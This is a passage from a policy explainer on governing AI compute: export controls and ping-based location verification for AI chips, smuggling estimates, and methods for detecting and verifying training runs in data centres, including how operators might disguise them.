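Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid the problem by attaching duties to companies. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, and they expect that group to change more slowly than its products.

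A company-based rule would have covered OpenAI's mini models however little compute their training took, provided OpenAI spent enough overall. It could also address risks that do not belong to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing a valuable training method. Regulators already oversee whole firms in banking and insurance, where products change quickly and the danger often depends on how the firm operates.

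Spending is easier to audit than FLOPs because companies already keep accounts, but the $1 billion test would still need rules for which research counts as general-purpose AI and how to treat spending by subsidiaries and partners. The test would also miss a small company that fine-tuned someone else's powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to reduce the role of model-based rules without abolishing them. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, using compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

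### Rules for models in use

Regulators could also write rules for inference. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring models in use, verifying facts about them or enforcing limits on them. He gave 15 the top rating, which means the underlying technology is already in commercial production at a major provider. A mechanism can get this rating even if nobody has built the complete regulatory tool or shown that it resists attack.

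The high ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. Ansari judged none of the mechanisms adequate against a state-level operator with advanced skills. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, but controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

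Identity checks on cloud customers show why a rule for training may not transfer easily to inference. A cloud provider can ask who is behind a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Inference reaches the same provider as a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by software, and checking each one would intrude much more on people's privacy than checking each training run. Ansari's ratings cover the major commercial providers. The checks are less effective when people run a model on their own computers.

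## Can AI chips be located after they are sold?

Besides setting compute thresholds for developers, governments can limit who gets the chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions and can block a sale it knows about. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export.

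A chip can change hands several times on its way to the user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner (2026) in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but make them in other countries, and that a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Invoices are a poor guide to where the chips went. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, or 18 percent of its revenue, while its shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent.

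The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to make it possible to check where AI chips are. The chip industry has mainly objected that this may not be feasible.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their own version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of the eight, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

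In July 2025, several trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, SIA president John Neuffer said his members could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. He also warned that unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips abroad. DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* contains his full statement.

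Neuffer's objection covers only part of what the bill would allow. Under the version that a House committee passed in the same month, the Commerce Department could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, which need no new technology on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the passage that gives the department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". With these limits, the department could hardly require the impossible. The greater risk is that it will decide that very little is practicable.

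Foster later said that Nvidia, an SIA member, had taken a different view in private. In November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published his account of technical discussions in which the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that the account comes from one lawmaker, who said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also cosponsors the bill, so he has a reason to present it as workable. He said he had not asked the representatives why Nvidia didn't adopt such tools voluntarily.

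The Chip Security Act is in the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text on December 8, 2026. It was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, but they were not yet law.

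### What Nvidia has said and done in public

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Later that year, after the Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they should not have them.

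In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could help prevent smuggling. When *MIT Technology Review* asked about this in October 2026, Nvidia replied that the known diversion of chips was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

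Nvidia's position changed within weeks, as Congress investigated reports that Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 30 that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are. Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), which also reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), described Fleet Intelligence as technology that Nvidia had deployed "to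 help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

These public steps are better evidence than Foster's recollection. Nvidia requires foreign customers to prove where their chips are, so it evidently thinks its software can produce useful proof. The steps do not show whether the software would still work if a customer tried to deceive Nvidia, which a government would need to know before relying on it.

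### Timing a chip's reply

The on-chip method that researchers favour is ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signed reply. It works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number using a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
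3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Only a device with that chip's key could have produced it, and nobody could have prepared it in advance, because nobody knew the number.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

If the round trip took a time t and signals travel at a speed v, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

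d ≤ v × t / 2

The distance is divided by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so it covers 3,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, and the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. A regulator who can't be sure of the route should use the larger figure, since nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum.

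The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. If the signature always takes at least 2 milliseconds, the server can subtract that time, which lowers the limit from 1,500 km to 1,200 km. Any delay the server doesn't subtract makes the chip look farther away than it is. A dishonest owner can delay a reply, but can't make a distant chip answer faster than the speed of light allows.

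The reply time places the chip somewhere inside a circle around the server. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, but it could still be in Malaysia, Singapore or much of Thailand. Adding servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. The precision a regulator needs depends on the country. Even a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would only place the chip within 150 km, and the Chinese border is closer than that, so the reply could not by itself rule out China.

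Satellite positioning would be much more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 introductory paper by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that timing was hard to falsify and precise enough to be useful for export controls.

A late or missing reply proves much less than a quick one. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a firewall, or the network may be congested. An inspector can conclude almost nothing from one chip that doesn't reply, but she has good reason to visit if half of a company's chips stop replying in the same month and don't resume.

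### A demonstration and a price

Transformer reports that engineers successfully demonstrated the exchange on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, with servers from Google's cloud service. The demonstration relied on the chip's existing ability to prove its identity cryptographically. It shows that the technology exists, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy across many countries and networks, or about what happens when a chip's owner tries to cheat.

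Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar on a larger scale, tracking its own AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns those chips, runs the buildings and wants the system to work, while smugglers would try to defeat it.

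Brass and Aarne thought a version requiring only new software would be feasible and relatively cheap. According to the institute's estimates, reported in Transformer, updating the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip, might cost less than $1 million. The institute also expected to need 100 to 500 servers near the world's main data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting servers from cloud providers, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost. These estimates exclude the wages of the investigators who would follow up suspicious results.

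Critics also objected to the original bill's 180-day deadline, saying that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. That would be a serious problem if the method needed a redesign, but James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said Nvidia's documentation showed that the processors already contained the necessary key. In one estimate, the institute said the industry could put the system in place in as little as six months. The committee's later text allows a year.

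According to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, the trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. The group objects that nobody can meet this condition while the industry opposes deployment. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds may now provide some of the missing experience, and a government could get more by starting with a few large exporters before extending the duty to the rest. The complaint that the technology is "untested" is partly reasonable, because a software fault on hundreds of thousands of chips could be expensive, and a staged introduction would address that concern.

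### Comparing pings with inspections

In a CSET study of the alternatives, published in the autumn of 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five categories of method: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, ping-based verification, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

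CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET therefore recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which in practice means one of those two.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, server checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is probably because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can check additional chips at almost no extra cost.

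The results of the ten million simulated scenarios depend on assumptions that nobody has yet tested against real smugglers. Even if a method finds more diverted chips per dollar than inspections do, it could still miss most of them.

Feldgoise said that ping-based verification has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness" and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He still expects it to help by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on getting around it. He thinks enforcement cannot prevent smuggling completely and should aim to find and break up the large networks. Physical inspections would still be useful for following up a suspicious result.

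Audits are less useful if chip owners know the date in advance, because they can prepare. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, noticed that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not say that they must be random or at short notice.

### How many chips there are to find

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) sets its own estimate beside two others, one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Because newer chips are more powerful, Epoch AI also converts the totals into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power. The ranges in brackets are the ones to which each estimate gives a 90 percent probability:

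| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Tavenner likewise cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the two years. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk based its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS.

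Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have been diverted or gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers were selling such chips in China and how many each one sold. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Before any allowance for false allegations, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if that share is 80 percent, and 3 million if it is 10 percent. Epoch AI found no good evidence for choosing between these rates.

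Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's "drop in the bucket". Epoch AI's middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The known allegations alone, if true, amount to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace the likely routes of chips. Some chips appear to reach Chinese universities, and others pass through countries in Southeast Asia. Kondi also describes the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under scrutiny in the United States. Unlike a ping, such records can show who bought chips and through whom.

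A location check would be well suited to most of the known cases. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case is proven. Megaspeed has said that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that he had not believed it was diverting chips. But if 50,000 of a customer's 136,000 chips had stopped responding to a server in Malaysia, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had a reason to ask about them before any press reports appeared.

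In two of Epoch AI's cases, chips sold for about $25,000 each. At that price, the largest server network in the institute's estimate would cost as much per year as 500 chips, about 0.2 percent of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025. The network would not have to catch many smuggled chips to be worth the money, although this comparison leaves out the costs to Nvidia and its customers.

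### Security and trust

Any software on a chip can have flaws, and mandatory software would give attackers the same target in data centres around the world. The method also depends on keeping the keys secret, because anyone who copied a chip's key could have another device answer for it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require the secretary of commerce to ensure that the mechanisms do not introduce exploitable weaknesses, and would forbid features that disable a chip without due process. Outside experts would still have to test the software, because a legal duty to avoid flaws does not prevent them.

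Foreign customers may not believe these assurances. A government that fears American surveillance might buy from the Chinese company Huawei instead, even if its chips are slower. The ping itself reveals little, since it doesn't need to read the data on the chip or give an exact address, and it doesn't need to shut anything down. The objection would be stronger against a bill Foster plans to introduce in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect, and a foreign buyer could reasonably regard that as a kind of kill switch.

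The rule could reduce trust, though how much is uncertain, and a loss of trust would not make it infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require location checks from foreign neoclouds suggests that the company expects at least some customers to accept them.

### Chips that cannot or will not answer

Some data centres, including military ones, are not connected to the internet for security reasons, so a server cannot ping their chips. The CAIS Action Fund proposes on-site audits for these sites. Audits cost more per chip than pinging, but a regulator would need them only where there is a good reason to be offline, and could treat any unexplained failure to respond at other sites as suspicious.

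Chips already sold are harder to cover. Those with suitable keys could support location checks after a software update, but the owner would have to install it, and someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to. The committee's text also covers chips that owners re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it could apply to some older chips when they change hands legally. It would do little about the hundreds of thousands that are probably in China already. Those will lose value as faster chips come out, which will narrow the gap but not close it.

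### Who follows up the leads

People have to investigate the alarms that a location system produces. Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". Suppose servers check a million chips and, in any given week, 2 percent fail to respond for innocent reasons such as repairs. BIS would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to explain, far more than its staff could visit. It would have to group the alarms by owner and start with companies that have unusually many unresponsive chips.

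Supporters see this as the main benefit, since a ranked list of suspects helps a small agency do more. The government has already tried a more laborious method. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that officials had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Officials have to suspect a shipment before they hide a tracker in it, but a ping can alert them to chips they didn't already suspect.

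Confirming that a chip is in China does not bring it back. US officials can prosecute the people they can arrest and stop further sales to the companies involved, but smugglers can close a shell company and open another. Faster detection helps by giving a smuggling network less time to place more orders.

### Chips that are where they should be

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI notes that current US export controls generally permit such rentals unless the customer is on a sanctions list or the use is prohibited.

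A ping would correctly place these chips in Malaysia, but it would not show who was using them or for what. This is the central objection in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A processor in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The article also calls real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale", which is too strong for country-level checks on data-centre chips, given the evidence from the H100 and CSET's assessment. But it is right that location does not reveal how rented chips are used. If Congress wanted to restrict remote use, BIS would need to know who the cloud company's customers are and perhaps what their programs are doing.

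## Can regulators check what large computing clusters are used for?

To find out what AI chips are being used for, a regulator has to locate the cluster, recognise when it is training a model, and establish what it trained. Public documents and satellite images already help a good deal in locating clusters. If the regulator can't rely on the owner's word, proving what a cluster trained depends largely on hardware that nobody has built.

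### Finding the cluster

Epoch AI's map of AI data centres is a practical test of how much an outsider can find using news reports, building permits, company statements and commercial satellite images. When it launched in November 2025, the map covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, according to the *AI data centers* page. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share for December 3 at an estimated 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

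Large AI data centres are easy to tell from warehouses because they have big cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of one county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

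Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these details, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power capacity. It once got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building after misidentifying the cooling equipment.

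The other half of the world's AI computing power may be missing from Epoch AI's data because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But the sites it found may have been easier to find than others would be, since most of their owners were not hiding them and many American local governments publish permits online. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

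A government could go further by inspecting suspicious sites and demanding records from companies that supply data centres. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect these methods to work poorly against a data centre that is hidden, for example underwater, and whose staff keep secrets well.

Smaller clusters are harder to identify by their electricity demand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that. 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and California's 10^26 in about five months. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 percent of its maximum speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI thinks most leading training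 runs use. A cluster a tenth of that size draws about 1 MW, similar to a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse.

Satellites can also photograph heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates both ordinary and infrared imagery as highly feasible within a year, and suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature stays nearly constant all day. But heat shows only that machines are running, not what they are computing. The satellite company SatVu, for example, published a heat image of a busy computing site that was the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

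For rented chips, a cloud provider's billing records are more useful than satellite images. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. A customer can give a false name but can hardly alter those figures, which also give an upper limit on how much computation the customer did. A thousand H100s running at top 8-bit speed for a month could do only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer who rented that many for a month, and had no chips elsewhere, cannot have crossed the EU's threshold, so nobody needs to inspect what it ran.

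### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

If a customer had enough computing power, someone has to work out how it was used. Workload classification means inferring this from signals such as power use, network traffic and processor activity, without reading the customer's code or data. Samar Ansari's April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures.

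The experiment behind this figure used only AI training jobs, so it could not test whether classifiers can tell AI training from other computing. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who had written only that classifiers could distinguish "AI workloads" across ten architectures. They cite *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used the records of 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer at MIT. Tang, Chen and colleagues made those records by running common neural networks and labelling each job by hand, as they describe in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022).

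The software therefore had to identify which kind of network a chip was training, such as one for recognising images or one for processing language, and it was right more than 95 percent of the time. The test did not require it to distinguish training from a climate simulation or from a finished chatbot answering its users, which a regulator would need it to do.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in counters can reveal that it is being used for AI training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including AI training, inference (the use of a finished model), scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine counters on each chip once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2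 percent accuracy, detecting 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other jobs.

### How many alarms would be genuine

Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose that 1 percent of the jobs on a cloud are training runs that the law requires someone to report, and that a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, 100 are reportable, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 jobs. Only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16 percent, are correct. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are reportable, s is the share of those that the classifier catches and f is the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags,

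share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

A second check can raise this share considerably. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 jobs, and assumes that investigators act only when every check flags a job:

| Checks | Reportable jobs flagged, out of 100 | Other jobs flagged, out of 9,900 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 95% accurate | 95 | 495 | 16% |
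| One, with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Two, each 95% accurate | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Three, each 95% accurate | 86 | 1 | 99% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97 percent of the classifier's flags were correct, because most of the recorded jobs were training. That share would be far lower on a cloud where reportable training is rare.

The last two rows are optimistic because they assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier based on power use misclassifies a scientific simulation as training, another may well do the same. Each extra check also lets more reportable runs through.

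Billing records make a better second check because they measure something different. Suppose they show that 9,500 of the 10,000 jobs were too small to be reportable. The classifier then examines only the remaining 500. It flags 95 of the 100 reportable jobs and 20 of the 400 others, so 83 percent of its flags are correct.

Heim and colleagues also suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, then investigating when the signals don't match the declaration. Honest developers will declare their runs, which leaves far fewer undeclared. If developers declare 95 of the 100, the classifier will probably catch all or nearly all of the remaining five and raise the same 20 false alarms. Four in five flags will then be wrong, but a regulator could investigate 25 cases by asking each customer for an explanation.

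### When the operator disguises its work

Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari did so within months. Over five rounds, they invented ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference and imitated cryptocurrency mining. The original classifier caught some of the first disguises as little as 6 percent of the time. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen and an average of 95.2 percent of those it had not, excluding the last round.

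In that round, the evader had a copy of the classifier, so it could monitor how likely its work was to be flagged and switch to other work until that likelihood fell. The retrained classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of such attacks when the particular method was not in its training data. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

Training on several chips at once was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or better, because the chips have to exchange data. This is encouraging because large models need thousands of chips, but the experiments used no more than eight. They also assumed that the counter readings were genuine. A cloud customer cannot normally change the provider's counter readings, but a company that owns its chips could give the regulator false ones.

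An inspector could avoid this problem by bringing her own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even without earlier examples of that disguise.

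It caught the fourth disguise, which hid short bursts of LoRA among long stretches of inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of weights. An extra detection rule raised the rate to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule for this disguise, so it may not work against others. LoRA was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari. Because LoRA is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a new one, these results are more worrying for rules about fine-tuning than for rules about the largest training runs.

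### A meter on the building

Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one meter on the whole building's supply would be enough to detect training. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips all calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length.

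The beat drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame. Their software then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score, which rises when the path follows a strong oscillation and falls when it jumps between frequencies.

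In simulations, the software caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Greatly varying how much work the chips did between pauses was the only one of eight ways to hide the beat that often worked. The best version of this disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the software still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

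All the power readings came from a computer model of a data centre, and the part that represents inference has not been checked against real measurements. Other work whose power use rises and falls regularly, including some kinds of inference in large batches, could cause false alarms. An operator could install batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each burst, which would hide the pattern from the meter. Some data centres may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. An inspector would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

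Since a meter can often reveal that training is happening, it might seem able to measure how much. It does this badly. The same three researchers explain why in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy that a chip uses for one operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an operator declares D operations, which could honestly cost anything from r_min to r_max joules each. It runs them as cheaply as possible and spends the energy it saves on H hidden operations, which cost r_h each. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the total looks honest as long as

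H ≤ (r_max − r_min) × D / r_h

As a made-up example, suppose 100 units of declared work could use between 1 and 1.4 joules each, and hidden work uses 0.8 joules per unit. The operator could save up to 40 joules on the declared work, enough for 50 hidden units.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the researchers found a way to hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's full capacity. Their upper limit, which assumes every uncertainty favours the operator, was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector could also rerun the declared work and knew more about how the chips were operating. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a power meter alone whether a training run stayed below a compute threshold.

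### Replaying the training

Regulators can know that a cluster was used for training without knowing what it trained. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which Ansari describes. A developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the earlier save, and checks that the result matches the later one. The idea was that faking a convincing series of saves would take as much work as training the model.

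But forgery can take much less computation. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so even an honest replay of the training does not match exactly, and the inspector has to allow small differences. A forger can use that allowance to link saved versions of the model that real training never produced.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to regulation. His scheme relies on hashes, short codes calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The scheme has four steps:

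1. Software built into each chip occasionally calculates a hash of the weights the chip is holding, and stores it or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, with the data, settings and saved weights, and at first gives the inspectors only its hashes.
3. The inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask for a transcript that explains each hash they find.
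4. The two sides check the transcript on a cluster that they both trust, so the inspectors never see the raw data. They can also test there whether the model follows the rules.

Big runs are hard to hide from such a sample. If a secret run uses 10,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, 30 chips chosen at random have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it uses only 100 chips, the chance is about 3 percent. The sample also has to be drawn from all the company's chips, so the scheme depends on finding all its clusters first.

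Shavit left the hardest part, a secure and efficient way to check a transcript, to future research. He also noted that the cost of checking would rise in proportion to the computation a developer uses, and that companies would accept an extra 1 percent much more easily than an extra 20 percent.

Checking inference raises a similar problem, since an operator could claim that its chips were serving users when they were training a model. Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs that an answer came from a particular model. But according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a "hollow" model can pass these proofs with little computation, which would leave its operator with spare computing power.

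### Chips that vouch for their own work

Special hardware could make some of this replaying unnecessary. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed record of what ran there. A developer could use one to run a regulator's safety test on a secret model, and the regulator would receive a signed score without seeing the weights. In principle, the developer could also prove that it left a banned dataset out of training or stayed below a compute threshold.

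Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected environment, which cloud companies use to keep customers' data private. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. He relied on a 2025 report, which also said that Nvidia planned to add this support in its next generation of chips, so this limit may already have eased. Security is a more lasting worry. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older protected environment, SGX. The H100's protections are meant to prevent snooping by software and do not stop the chip's owner from attacking it physically.

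Engineers could also build a meter into the chip to count its operations. Ansari compares three designs:

- The cheapest would adapt counters that chips already have. But engineers built those for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's basic software.
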